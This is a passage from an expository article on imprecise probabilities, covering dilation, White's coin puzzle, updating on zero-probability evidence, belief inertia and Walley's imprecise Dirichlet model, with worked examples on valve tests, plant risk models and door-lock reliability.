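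The manufacturer can therefore prevent dilation without measuring any error rate. If its engineers are sure, from how ultrasound travels through metal, that a flaw never makes a pass more likely, then t is at most 0.09. The probability of a flaw then ranges from 0 to 10% after a pass and from 10% to 100% after a failure, so a pass cannot raise it and a failure cannot lower it. The range after a failure is still very wide, but it now has a useful lower bound.

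When the starting probability is uncertain, disagreement about whether an alarm raises or lowers the risk is not enough to cause dilation, where the range widens whatever the test result. Suppose one model gives a hazard a probability of 10%, which rises to 30% after an alarm and falls to 5% without one. A second model gives it 50%, which falls to 20% after an alarm and rises to 80% without one. An alarm then narrows the range from 10–50% to 20–30%. Pedersen and Wheeler propose a condition on all the models near each end of the updated range, which they say holds exactly when dilation occurs. But the set containing these two models and their weighted averages meets that condition without dilating, so the condition cannot be sufficient.

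### Expected change and the value of free evidence

Under a single distribution, the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the present probability. This follows from the law of total probability, which also ruled out sure loss for the prisoners. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will raise her probability should therefore have raised it already. For the valves, the average is 0.9 × t/0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 10t), which equals 0.1 for every t.

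This rule does not hold for the ends of a range. The lower end of the range for the probability of a flaw is 10% before the test and 0 after either result. The upper end is 1/9 after a pass and 1 after a failure, so its average is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, twice the starting value. The manufacturer can predict both movements before it runs the test. Under each distribution in the credal set, however, the average probability after the test is still 10%. The 0 after a pass comes from the perfect test and the 0 after a failure comes from the perverse one, so no single distribution gives both zeros.

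This matters because of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It concerns someone who has a single distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Good showed that such a person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. If U(a | E) is the expected utility of option a given evidence E, then

$$\max_a\sum_i P(E_i)\,U(a\mid E_i)\;\le\;\sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_a U(a\mid E_i).$$

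On the left, she picks a single option for all results. On the right, she can pick a different option for each result or the same one every time, so the right-hand side cannot be smaller.

Suppose the manufacturer earns 100 euros on a sound valve, loses 850 euros on a flawed one, and can scrap a valve at no cost. Without a test, it expects to earn 90 − 85 = 5 euros per valve if it ships them all. If it knew t was 0.02, it would ship only the valves that pass and expect 88 − 17 = 71 euros. With the useless test, it would still expect 5 euros. If it knew the test was perverse, it would ship only the valves that fail and expect 10 euros. So the test doesn't have a negative value under any single member.

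But the manufacturer doesn't know t, and the best plan for a good test is the opposite of the best plan for a perverse one. A person who judges each option by its worst expected value may pay not to see the result, a payment Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld call "negative tuition". According to Pedersen and Wheeler, dilation first came up in Levi and Seidenfeld's reaction to Good's theorem, and Good's 1974 reply is the first published record of it. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld credit an earlier version of the theorem to the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

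Stewart and Nielsen object to treating the conflict with Good's theorem as a reason to insist on exact probabilities, because exact probabilities do not always satisfy the theorem either. If there are infinitely many possible results, and probabilities need to add up only over finite collections of events, an event's probability can lie outside the range of its updated values. Free evidence can then have negative value even for someone with a single distribution. The objection has little force for a test with two results, where exact probabilities do guarantee Good's conclusion.

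### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White used dilation in 2010 to argue that imprecise probabilities are irrational. In his puzzle, a woman has no idea whether a statement q is true, but her friend knows. The friend paints over both sides of a fair coin so that she can't tell which is heads. He then writes whichever of "q" and "not q" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "q" facing up.

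She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if q is true, so she must give both the same probability or the same range. Before the toss she gave heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair. If she gave q a range from 0 to 1 because she knew nothing about it, at least one of the two must change. White thinks that neither should. The toss was fair, so it seems to give her no evidence about q, and a statement she knows nothing about seems to give her no evidence about how the coin landed. Both can stay the same only if q had a probability of 1/2 from the start.

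The generalized Bayes rule gives a different result. Take a member of her credal set that gives q the probability β. "q" comes up if the coin lands heads and q is true, with probability β/2, or if it lands tails and q is false, with probability (1 − β)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{“}q\text{” comes up})=\frac{\beta/2}{1/2}=\beta.$$

The probability of q is also β, the same as before the toss. If "not q" comes up, the probability of heads is 1 − β. Since β can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of q keeps its range, while the probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1, whichever side lands up. Dempster's rule instead changes the probability of q, as it did with the boxer and the wrestler, and gives both heads and q a probability of 1/2.

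James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise probabilities, replied to White in 2011. In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, he distinguishes between events that are uninformative about each other because they are independent and events that are uninformative because they interact in an unknown way. Treating "q" coming up as independent of heads means claiming that every member of the set gives q a probability of exactly 1/2, which nothing in the story justifies. Joyce thinks the writing is very relevant to how the coin landed, even for someone who knows nothing about q.

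This is easier to accept if we imagine other people watching the same toss. A bystander who was 90% sure of q would become 90% sure that the coin landed heads, and one who was 90% sure that q was false would become 90% sure of tails. White presumably agrees with both. For the woman in the puzzle, the writing is evidence of unknown strength and direction, which is different from no evidence. Similarly, the 10% described all valves, but a valve that has failed belongs to a smaller group whose flaw rate nobody has measured.

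Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. They argue that independence splits into several concepts when there is a set of distributions rather than just one. Two events are *completely stochastically independent* if they are independent under every distribution in the set. An event is *epistemically irrelevant* to another if learning whether it occurred leaves the other's range unchanged. Epistemic irrelevance is the weaker condition. Suppose that the flaw rate is either 20% or 80% among valves that pass a test, and either 20% or 80% among valves that fail, in any combination. The range for a flaw is 20% to 80% before the test and after either result, so the result is epistemically irrelevant to the flaw. But the two are not completely stochastically independent, because in two of the four combinations the flaw rate is four times as high in one group as in the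 other.

They accuse White of confusing these concepts, and Joyce of assuming that the theory forces the coin's range to widen. They agree with Joyce that the writing and the toss are dependent, but argue that someone who judges the writing irrelevant to heads can put that judgement into the model and keep heads at 1/2. They call dilation "improper" when it comes from a model that leaves out such knowledge. They say they are less concerned with whether this is the correct model of the puzzle than with showing what the theory can represent.

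The compromise doesn't work if she updates each member by Bayes' rule. Suppose every member gives heads a probability of 1/2 after either side comes up. The statement q is true if "q" comes up on heads or "not q" comes up on tails. Every member therefore gives q half the probability of "q" plus half the probability of "not q", which is exactly 1/2, as White said. When the starting probability is exact, irrelevance and complete independence are equivalent. She can keep heads at 1/2 and q open only by not applying Bayes' rule when the coin lands. Joyce's answer seems better because it needs no exception to the rule.

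### Critics who are not persuaded

Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's defence fails. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires a person's present probabilities to agree with the ones she expects to have later. In White's puzzle, she knows before the toss that her range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side comes up. Reflection seems to require her to adopt that range before the toss, but her knowledge that the coin is fair requires 1/2. Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise probabilities must either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the rational probabilities in White's case are exact.

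One possible reason comes from the law of total probability. Reflection is plausible for a single distribution because the present probability is an average of the future ones. This holds for each member of her credal set. A member with β = 0.9 gives heads 90% if "q" comes up and 10% if "not q" comes up, and these average to 50%. Only the range violates Reflection, because it combines the β = 0 member after one result with the β = 1 member after the other. This is a good reply for someone who uses a range as a sensitivity analysis. It is less convincing on Levi's view, where the whole set is the person's opinion and she can foresee exactly how it will change.

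Other critics have tried to change the rules. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always choosing the most precise estimate available, which in the valve case means staying at 10% after a failure. This conflicts with Bayesian updating and could be a serious mistake if the test is good. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds layers of uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Dilation can still happen in the lower layers, but the highest layer implies ordinary probabilities that effectively do not dilate. This result depends partly on a conjecture.

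Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, show that following standard medical guidance can lead doctors to dilation. A doctor estimates the probability that a patient is ill, then applies Bayes' rule using the test's detection rate and false-alarm rate. When those rates are uncertain, the standard advice in the medical literature is to repeat the calculation for every admissible pair of rates. A pair is useless if the two rates are equal. Obradović and Ziegler prove that a test can dilate the doctor's estimate exactly when the admissible pairs include a useless pair and at least one that is not useless. Their definition of dilation is weaker than Seidenfeld and Wasserman's, since it requires only that the old probability remain possible after each result alongside new ones. Under this definition, the valve test would therefore count as dilating even after the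 engineers had ruled out perverse tests.

Such uncertainty is common because researchers usually evaluate a new test against another test that also makes mistakes. An influential study from early 2020 recommended chest CT scans for detecting COVID-19. It estimated that the scans were positive in 96.5% of patients who had tested positive by PCR. But PCR can be wrong, so the data only put bounds on the scans' detection rate for the disease itself. Obradović and Ziegler reanalysed the study and found that it did not rule out dilation. This does not establish that dilation occurred, because they started from the assumption that the test causes dilation and checked whether the data refuted it.

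They also report that in a 2023 experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva, people did not behave as standard models predict when information caused dilation. This result does not settle how people should respond to such information.

### When can a range be sure to narrow?

The generalized Bayes rule prevents contraction because, as in the prisoners' case, the lowest starting probability in the set cannot rise after every result. In *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), who call contraction "constriction", prove that no experiment with finitely many results can narrow a range after every result, even by moving only one end.

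The exception needs infinitely many results and a range whose ends no member reaches. Suppose there is one member for every probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The experiment has one possible result for each fraction q in that interval. A member that starts at x considers the result for q to be

$$\frac{(1-x)\,q}{x\,(1-q)}$$

times as likely if the event is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, this result moves every member to exactly q. So whatever happens, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 shrinks to a single number. Each member expects to rise after some results and fall after others, which is consistent. A member at exactly 0.4 would have to rise after every result, and no distribution can expect that, which is why the set must leave out its end points.

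No real inspection is like this. Caprio and Seidenfeld also describe several ways to narrow a range without new evidence. In one, the members of a group repeatedly replace their probabilities with weighted averages of everyone's until they agree. In another, an analyst picks the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the most evenly spread one that her constraints allow. These may be sensible ways to reach a decision, but neither adds information about the valves.

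### Does dilation increase disagreement overall?

Dilation concerns a single event. Stewart and Nielsen ask whether the members also move further apart in general. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The spread of a credal set is the largest distance between any two of its members. If the spread increases no matter what the evidence turns out to be, Stewart and Nielsen call this *distention*.

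They show that dilation does not imply distention with an example much like White's. Two distributions give an event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both treat a fair coin toss as independent of G. Let A be the event that G occurs and the coin lands heads, or that G does not occur and it lands tails. Both distributions give A a probability of 1/2. After heads, they give it 0.1 and 0.9, and after tails they give it 0.9 and 0.1. The range for A has widened from a single value to a span of 0.8, but the spread of the set stays at 0.8. The two distributions already disagreed about G, and learning the result of the toss makes their probabilities for A depend on their probabilities for G.

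In the valve case, the spread of the set can fall even as the range for a flaw widens. Before the test, the members disagree most about whether the result will be misleading, meaning that a flawed valve passes or a sound one fails. The probability of this is 2t, which ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the spread is 0.2. After a pass, the members disagree most about whether the valve is flawed. That probability ranges from 0 to 1/9, so the spread drops to about 0.11. After a failure, the spread rises to 1, the largest possible value.

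Distention can also occur without dilation. In another of Stewart and Nielsen's examples, two distributions are 0.1 apart before an experiment and either 0.17 or 0.107 apart afterwards, although no event's range widens after both results. They point out that neither phenomenon is strange if one thinks of the set as a group of people. Two engineers may agree that 10% of valves are flawed, but one believes that t is 0.02 and the other that it is 0.1. If a valve fails and both update correctly, the first gives it an 80% probability of being flawed and the second gives it 0%.

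More evidence often brings such people's opinions back together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under broad conditions, two Bayesians who keep observing the same evidence will almost certainly converge if they agree at the start about which events are impossible. Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld later extended this result to certain credal sets. Short-term dilation is compatible with this convergence, but Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman show in *Divisive conditioning* (1997) that dilation persists in the long run in some models that statisticians use to check how much their conclusions depend on the starting distribution.

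Another 10,000 test results would not help the manufacturer distinguish a good test from a perverse one, because every member of the credal set implies that 90% of valves will pass. Cutting open valves that failed the test would help, because all of them would be flawed if the test were perfect and none would be if it were perverse.

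## An incident that one risk model called impossible

In the valve case, every model predicted the test results equally well, so no result could count against any of them. The opposite extreme is an incident to which one of the models had given zero probability.

Suppose a chemical plant has two risk models for the coming year. In Model 1, the probability that the cooling system fails is zero. In Model 2, it is 0.01, and the probability of a catastrophe given a failure is 0.2. The cooling system then fails. What is the probability of a catastrophe?

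Model 2 gives 0.2. Model 1 gives no answer, because Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The generalized Bayes rule conditions every member of the credal set, so it needs an extension for evidence with a lower probability of zero. Walley's theory has two. Under *natural extension*, the range becomes vacuous for anything the evidence leaves open, so a catastrophe gets a range from 0 to 1. Under *regular extension*, the analyst drops the members that gave the evidence a probability of zero and conditions the rest:

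$$\underline{P}_{\mathrm{reg}}(H\mid E)=\inf_{P\in\Pi,\;P(E)>0}\frac{P(H\cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

Only model 2 remains, so the probability of catastrophe given the incident is exactly 0.2. Including weighted averages of the two models doesn't change this result. An average with weight w on model 2 gives the incident a probability of 0.01w and "incident and catastrophe" a probability of 0.002w, so the ratio is 0.2 for any w above zero.

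Natural extension has a rationale if the bounds are betting prices, though it looks perverse here. Miranda and Montes (2013), in *Coherent updating of 2-monotone previsions*, describe it as the least informative answer that is coherent with the prices a person set beforehand. Suppose that before the year starts, a person names the highest price she would pay for a contract that pays 100 euros if there is a catastrophe. The sale is cancelled if there is no incident. Under model 2, buying has a positive expected value below 20 euros and a negative one above. Under model 1, the sale is certain to be cancelled, so the expected value is zero at every price. Coherence requires the smaller of these two expected values to be zero at her highest price. If both models gave the incident a positive probability, only one price would meet this condition. Here every price from 0 to 20 euros meets it, and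 natural extension gives 0 while regular extension gives 20.

So coherence alone does not settle the choice between natural and regular extension. Miranda and Montes call natural extension arguably too uninformative, and one of their examples, retold here as a detective story, supports this. A detective is certain that the thief is Brown or Clark but has no idea which. She then learns that the thief is Adams or Brown, so it must be Brown. Regular extension gives Brown a probability of 1. Natural extension gives him a range from 0 to 1, because the lower probability of "Adams or Brown" was zero when the thief could still have been Clark.

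Regular extension gives the plant a precise answer only if the analyst has kept the two models themselves. Suppose she has stored only their bounds, which are 0 to 0.2% for an incident with a catastrophe and 0 to 0.8% for an incident without one. These bounds allow a distribution that gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.2% and 0, and another that gives them 0 and 0.8%. After the incident, a catastrophe is certain under the first distribution and impossible under the second, so its probability again ranges from 0 to 1. Miranda and Montes prove that this always happens with belief functions when the evidence had a lower probability of zero and a positive upper probability, because regular extension then excludes only what was already impossible or what the evidence contradicts.

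### One chance in a billion

Engineers rarely mean a probability of zero literally. Suppose the engineer who built model 1 changes the incident's probability from zero to one in a billion, and estimates that if the incident happened, the probability of a catastrophe would be 0.9, since a failure that got past every safeguard would probably have disabled them all. The lower probability of the incident is now positive, so natural and regular extension both reduce to the generalized Bayes rule. After the incident, the probability of a catastrophe ranges from 0.2 to 0.9.

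No event's probability under model 1 has changed by more than a billionth, but the upper end of the updated range has risen by 0.7. The range returns to 0.2 only if model 1 gives the incident a probability of exactly zero. At one chance in a trillion, the range would still be 0.2 to 0.9.

Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that this kind of jump cannot happen with a single distribution that gives the evidence positive probability. Nor can it happen with a credal set that gives the evidence positive lower probability. Both extensions can jump when the lower probability is zero but the upper probability is positive. Conditioning divides by the probability of the evidence, so a probability of one billionth magnifies tiny differences a billion times.

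His simplest example needs no rival models. An incident can have severity 1, 2 or 3, and an analyst's only judgement is that the expected severity is at least some number. She then learns that the severity is not 2. If her number was 2.001, the new expected severity is also at least 2.001. If it was 1.999, a difference too fine for anyone to judge, the new minimum is 1, because one probability distribution consistent with her judgement gave severity 2 a probability of 99.9% and severity 1 the remaining 0.1%.

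People often recommend ranges as robust, meaning insensitive to small errors in the assumptions. Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, replies that an analyst who gives a range still has to choose two exact numbers. At the plant, the answer depends heavily on the choice between zero and a billionth, but not on the choice between 0.01 and 0.02 in model 2.

Getting near 0.9 also takes an extreme opinion. Someone who gave the two models equal weight before the incident would now put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.20000007. To reach 0.55, someone would need to have favoured model 1 by ten million to one. The credal set has no weights, so the generalized Bayes rule treats that opinion like any other.

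### A cutoff for models that predicted badly

Cattaneo's remedy is the soft rule with cutoff α, already applied to the prisoners. At the plant, the highest probability that any member gave the incident is 0.01. With α = 0.01, the rule keeps only members that gave the incident at least a hundredth of that, or 0.0001. It removes model 1, which is far below that threshold, and averages that put nearly all their weight on model 1. The new range runs from 0.2 to 0.200007. As model 1's probability for the incident shrinks to zero, the range narrows smoothly to 0.2 instead of jumping.

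The smoothness depends on including the averages. If the credal set contains only the two models, the jump moves to the cutoff. Model 1 stays in the set if it assigned the incident a probability of 1.1 in 10,000, which makes the upper end 0.9, but it drops out if it assigned 0.9 in 10,000, which makes the answer 0.2. Cattaneo's proof of continuity assumes that the set contains every weighted average of any two members.

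Someone also has to choose α. Suppose model 1 had given the incident one chance in 100,000, a thousandth of what model 2 gave it. The lower end of the range is 0.2 for every cutoff, but the upper end varies a great deal:

| Cutoff α | Least probability a member must have given the incident | Upper probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 27% |
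| 0.002 | 1 in 50,000 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

An analyst could get almost any upper bound between 20% and 90% by adjusting α after seeing the evidence. She should at least choose α before the evidence arrives, though that does not make any particular value correct.

A cutoff can also discard a good assumption along with a bad one. Model 1 assumes that incidents are extremely rare and that they usually end in catastrophe. The incident is strong evidence against the first assumption but little evidence about the second. If the engineers have a separate reason to believe the second, such as a drawing that shows all the safeguards on one power supply, they should add a third model that assigns probability 0.01 to an incident and 0.9 to an incident ending in catastrophe. No cutoff would remove that model, and the range would be 0.2 to 0.9, with the engineers' separate reason supporting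 the upper end.

The soft rule can lead to sure loss, as it did for the prisoners. Cattaneo argues that a better cutoff could not prevent this, because full coherence is incompatible with continuous updating. The order of the evidence can also matter, since a discarded model cannot return when later evidence favours it. The analyst can fix this problem more easily by keeping every model, along with the probability it gave to all the evidence so far, and applying the cutoff to these probabilities each time she needs a range.

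### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

At the plant, the range narrowed to a single number because only one model was left. Dempster's rule can produce a single number even from total ignorance. *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip* (Gelman, 2006) introduced an example in which a witness reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the boxer beat the wrestler.

Before the report, half of the weight belongs to the set "heads, and either fighter wins" and half to "tails, and either fighter wins". Dempster's rule narrows these sets to "heads, and the boxer wins" and "tails, and the wrestler wins". Each set keeps its half of the weight, so the boxer's chance of winning goes from a range of 0 to 1 to exactly 1/2. It would also become 1/2 if the witness had reported that the coin and the fight disagree, so this is the most extreme form of contraction.

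For the generalized Bayes rule, let a be the probability of "heads, and the boxer wins" and b that of "tails, and the wrestler wins". The weights allow each to be anything from 0 to 1/2. After the report, the boxer's chance is

$$\frac{a}{a+b},$$

which can be anything from 0 to 1. Here too the lower probability of the evidence is zero, because a and b can both be zero. As Gong and Meng note, the calculation therefore leaves out the distributions that ruled agreement out, as regular extension does. Natural extension would give the same range.

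Dempster's rule gives 1/2 because, as with the prisoners, it matches maximum-likelihood updating. The highest possible probability of agreement is 1, and only the distribution with a = b = 1/2 reaches it. In that distribution, the boxer is certain to win if the coin lands heads and certain to lose if it lands tails. Applying the rule to a report that the results matched therefore amounts to assuming that they had to match, as they would if the coin decided the fight.

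Most people would instead assume that the toss is independent of the fight. Let π be the boxer's chance of winning. As with White's coin, the probability of agreement is then 1/2 for every π, and the report leaves the boxer's chance at π. Dempster's formula and the generalized Bayes rule now both give a range of 0 to 1. The precise answer appeared only because the weights on sets cannot express the coin's independence and so left it out.

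Gelman was dissatisfied with both answers. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) defends the range of 0 to 1 by considering extreme values of π. If the boxer was in fact almost certain to win, he is still almost certain to win after we learn that the coin matches the fight's result, so 1/2 is badly wrong. This argument seems decisive when the toss and the fight are independent, but it doesn't help an analyst who started with no information.

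### Why a vacuous range stays vacuous

Gong and Meng prove that she would be stuck in much more general circumstances. If the range for an event H is 0 to 1, and the evidence E has a positive lower probability, the generalized Bayes rule returns 0 to 1. The reason is short. For any member of the credal set,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\cap E)}{P(E)}\le\frac{P(H)}{\underline{P}(E)}.$$

Because the lower probability of H is zero, H has a probability of zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, under some members of the set. The denominator on the right is a fixed positive number, so the right-hand side can also be arbitrarily close to zero, and the updated lower probability is zero. The same argument for "not H" shows that the updated upper probability of H is 1.

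Even strong evidence leaves the range unchanged, although it greatly changes the odds for every member of the set except those at exactly 0 or 1. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely when a hazard is present as when it is absent. A member that started at one in a million moves to about one in a thousand, but one that started at one in a trillion moves only to about one in a billion. Ten independent alarms would multiply the odds by 10³⁰, but the set would still contain members at about 10⁻¹⁰, which started at 10⁻⁴⁰.

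A range that stops just short of 0 and 1 behaves very differently. If the analyst starts with 0.001 to 0.999, a single alarm changes it to about 0.5 to 0.999999. The new lower bound depends heavily on the old one, so she has learned less than the change suggests. If she had started with a lower bound of 0.000001, the new one would be only about 0.001.

Philosophers call it *belief inertia* when a range fails to move in response to new evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, presents it as a known problem for the view that a credal set should include every distribution compatible with the evidence. Someone who follows that view and has little evidence will often start with a range of 0 to 1.

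Seamus Bradley shows how this happens with repeated observations, using members that differ both in their starting probability and in how quickly they learn. A member with starting probability m and stubbornness φ moves to

$$\frac{h+\varphi m}{n+\varphi}$$

after h successes in n trials. Take 90 heads in 100 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. A member with m = 0.5 and φ = 2 now gives heads a probability of 89%. A member with m = 0.01 and φ = 1,000,000 has barely moved from 1%. If there is no limit on φ, the range stays at 0 to 1 after any number of tosses.

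Xu (2025) argues in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia also makes a person's opinion depend on whether she thought of a possibility before or after the evidence came in. For example, an engineer who first thinks of a failure mode after a hundred tests might choose a range that reflects their results. A colleague who thought of it before the tests and started with a range of 0 to 1 would still have that range afterward. This difference is hard to defend, because both have the same evidence and consider the same possibilities.

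In reply, Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not affect a large class of credal sets. It does not affect the 0.001 to 0.999 range, for instance. But Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, find a similar problem in sets that already contain a lot of information. If an analyst fixes finitely many features of the prior and leaves infinitely many open, then under general conditions the updated range is as wide as possible, however many data points she collects. Her conclusions are robust when the priors differ in only finitely many respects.

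The theorem requires evidence with a positive lower probability. It doesn't apply to near-ignorance priors, which are vacuous about the next observation but can still give informative predictions after updating, because their data have a lower probability of zero. Cattaneo shows that a small chance of misreporting removes this exception. With one such prior, seven successes in nine trials give success on the tenth a lower probability of 0.7. If each report has some chance of being wrong, however small, the data have a positive lower probability, because even a member of the prior that makes success almost impossible gives some probability to seven misreported successes. The theorem then applies, and the lower probability of success on the tenth trial falls from 0.7 to 0. With a cutoff of α = 0.01, it is 0.701 if the reports are always right and 0.704 if 1% of them are wrong.

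A cutoff also allows an analyst to start from complete ignorance, which Cattaneo considers a huge advantage. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* likewise restores learning with a small change to the updating rule, but accepts a weaker form of coherence in return. Suppose the credal set for the coin allows every fixed bias from 0 to 1, and all mixtures of them. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, regular extension still gives heads a range of 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.01 narrows the range to between 79% and 97%, and a cutoff of 0.1 narrows it to between 82% and 95%. This tenfold change in the cutoff moves each end by only two or three points, whereas after a single incident at the plant, lowering the cutoff tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, raised the upper probability of a catastrophe from 27% to 90%.

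## A run of tests without a failure

Suppose a train maker tests a new door lock 1,000 times and it never fails. The observed failure rate is zero, but setting the probability of failure on the next run to zero would treat failure as impossible, which 1,000 successful runs do not show. An analyst who starts with every possible prior has the opposite problem, because her range for that probability stays at 0 to 1 however long the tests go on, as it does for Bradley's coin.

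Walley's best-known model lies between these two answers. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) introduces it with a bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists six draws from the bag: blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The problem is to find the probability that the next marble is red.

A common method treats every mix of colours as equally likely at the start, which amounts to adding one imaginary marble of each colour to the count. If the analyst distinguishes only "red" and "not red", the estimated chance of red is 2/8, or 25%. If she distinguishes red, green and blue, it is 2/9, or 22%, and if she allows for 100 colours, it is 2/106, or about 2%. The estimate for the lock also depends on the categories. Counting only "holds" and "fails" gives the next run a 0.1% chance of failure, while listing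 ten separate ways to fail raises the total to 1%. Walley thinks an inference should not depend on how finely the outcomes are divided, and he designed his *imprecise Dirichlet model* to meet this requirement.

### From a set of priors to a range

The Dirichlet distributions are a standard family of priors for the shares of several outcomes. With two outcomes, they reduce to the beta distributions. Let θ be the lock's long-run failure rate. A beta prior with *strength* s and mean t has the density

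$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\theta^{\,st-1}(1-\theta)^{\,s(1-t)-1}.$$

The mean t is the probability that the first run fails, and the strength s determines how slowly the estimate changes as data come in. Walley's set contains every beta prior with one fixed value of s and any mean strictly between 0 and 1. The range for a failure on the first run is therefore vacuous, meaning that it extends from 0 to 1.

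Suppose that a of the first n runs fail. For a given θ, the probability of that record is θ^a(1 − θ)^(n−a). Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior density, which gives

$$p(\theta\mid\text{record})\;\propto\;\theta^{\,a+st-1}(1-\theta)^{\,n-a+s(1-t)-1}.$$

This is another beta distribution, with strength n + s and mean (a + st)/(n + s). The mean is again the probability that the next run fails. Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the range

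$$\frac{a}{n+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{a+s}{n+s}.$$

The analyst adds s imaginary runs to the real ones. The lower end of the range is the failure rate if the lock held in all the imaginary runs, and the upper end is the rate if it failed in all of them. After n clean runs, the range is 0 to s/(n + s). With s = 1, 999 clean runs give an upper probability of 1/1,000. If the lock then fails on run 1,000, the range becomes 1/1,001 to 2/1,001, or about 0.1% to 0.2%. If it holds, the range becomes 0 to 1/1,001.

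Listing more ways to fail does not change these numbers, because the imaginary runs are shared among all the outcomes and always total s. For the marbles, s = 1 gives red a range from 1/7 to 2/7, however many colours are possible.

The formula for the mean is the one used to update the estimate for Bradley's coin, with his stubbornness φ fixed at s. This assumption excludes anyone firmly convinced of a particular failure rate, such as 50%. Someone convinced of 50% would expect two runs to have different results half the time, but with s = 1, no member of Walley's set gives that event a probability above 1/4. The members initially give the lock every probability of holding between 0 and 1, but under all of them its later runs are likely to resemble its earlier ones, so a few runs can change their estimates a great deal.

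### A million further uses

A train fleet may use such locks millions of times. To find the upper probability of at least one failure in m further uses, take s = 1 and let the prior mean approach 1. After n clean runs, the next one is clean with probability n/(n + 1). If it is clean, there are now n + 1 clean runs, so the one after that is clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and so on. The probability that all m uses are clean is

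$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m-1}{n+m}=\frac{n}{n+m},$$

since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The upper probability of at least one failure is therefore

$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper probability of at least one failure is 1,000/2,000 = 50% for the next 1,000 uses and 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%, for the next million. The lower probability is still 0. The tests have reduced the range for the next run from 0–100% to 0–0.1%, but they have barely narrowed the range for a million uses. The maker would need a million clean tests to bring the upper probability for a million uses down to 50%, and 99 million to bring it down to 1%.

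It would be natural to blame the 0.999 on one absurdly pessimistic prior. But many other members of the set come close to it:

| Prior mean t | Failure on the next use, after 1,000 clean runs | At least one failure in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 97% |
| close to 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The uniform prior, which belongs to the set with s = 2, also gives 99.9%. An analyst can give a low probability of failure over a million uses only if they thought the lock very reliable before the tests began, because the tests alone are not enough evidence for it.

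If the failure rate were known to equal the one-use risk of 1/1,001, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 uses would be 63%, compared with 50% above. The figure above is lower because the rate is uncertain. Each further use without a failure is evidence that the rate is lower, so failures tend to cluster in the cases where the lock has a high failure rate.

All of these figures assume that the uses resemble the tests. If the maker tested the lock in a warm laboratory and the trains run through a Norwegian winter, the model does not account for the difference, because it assumes the same chance of failure in test runs and later uses.

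### How strong should the prior be?

Bernard describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the width of the range. Before any data the width is 1, and after s runs it is s/(s + s) = 1/2. If s is close to zero, the model becomes nearly certain after a single run. Walley suggested s = 1 or s = 2. The choice makes a large difference to a clean record:

| Strength s | Upper probability of failure on the next run, after 1 clean run | The same, after 1,000 clean runs | Upper probability of any failure in 1,000 further uses, after 1,000 clean runs |
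|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 1% | 99.9% |

When a lock has never failed in n tests, the upper probability of failure is about s/n. Setting s = 2 therefore gives roughly twice the risk that s = 1 does, whether the maker has run a thousand tests or a billion. People often say that the choice of prior stops mattering once there is enough data, which is true of a coin that lands heads about half the time, where s = 1 and s = 2 soon give almost the same range.

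The best argument for s = 1 is that it gives the same upper limit on the failure rate as the usual confidence method, which uses no prior. An engineer who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which 1,000 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time, which is 0.3%. After the same tests, the most pessimistic prior in Walley's set with s = 1 gives a probability of (1 − θ)^1,000 that the failure rate is above θ, and this equals 5% at exactly the same rate. Bernard traces the connection to a 1964 result by Thatcher, who showed that the usual upper and lower confidence limits for future observations each match a Bayesian limit, but that no single prior matches both. The two priors he needed are the extremes of Walley's set with s = 1.

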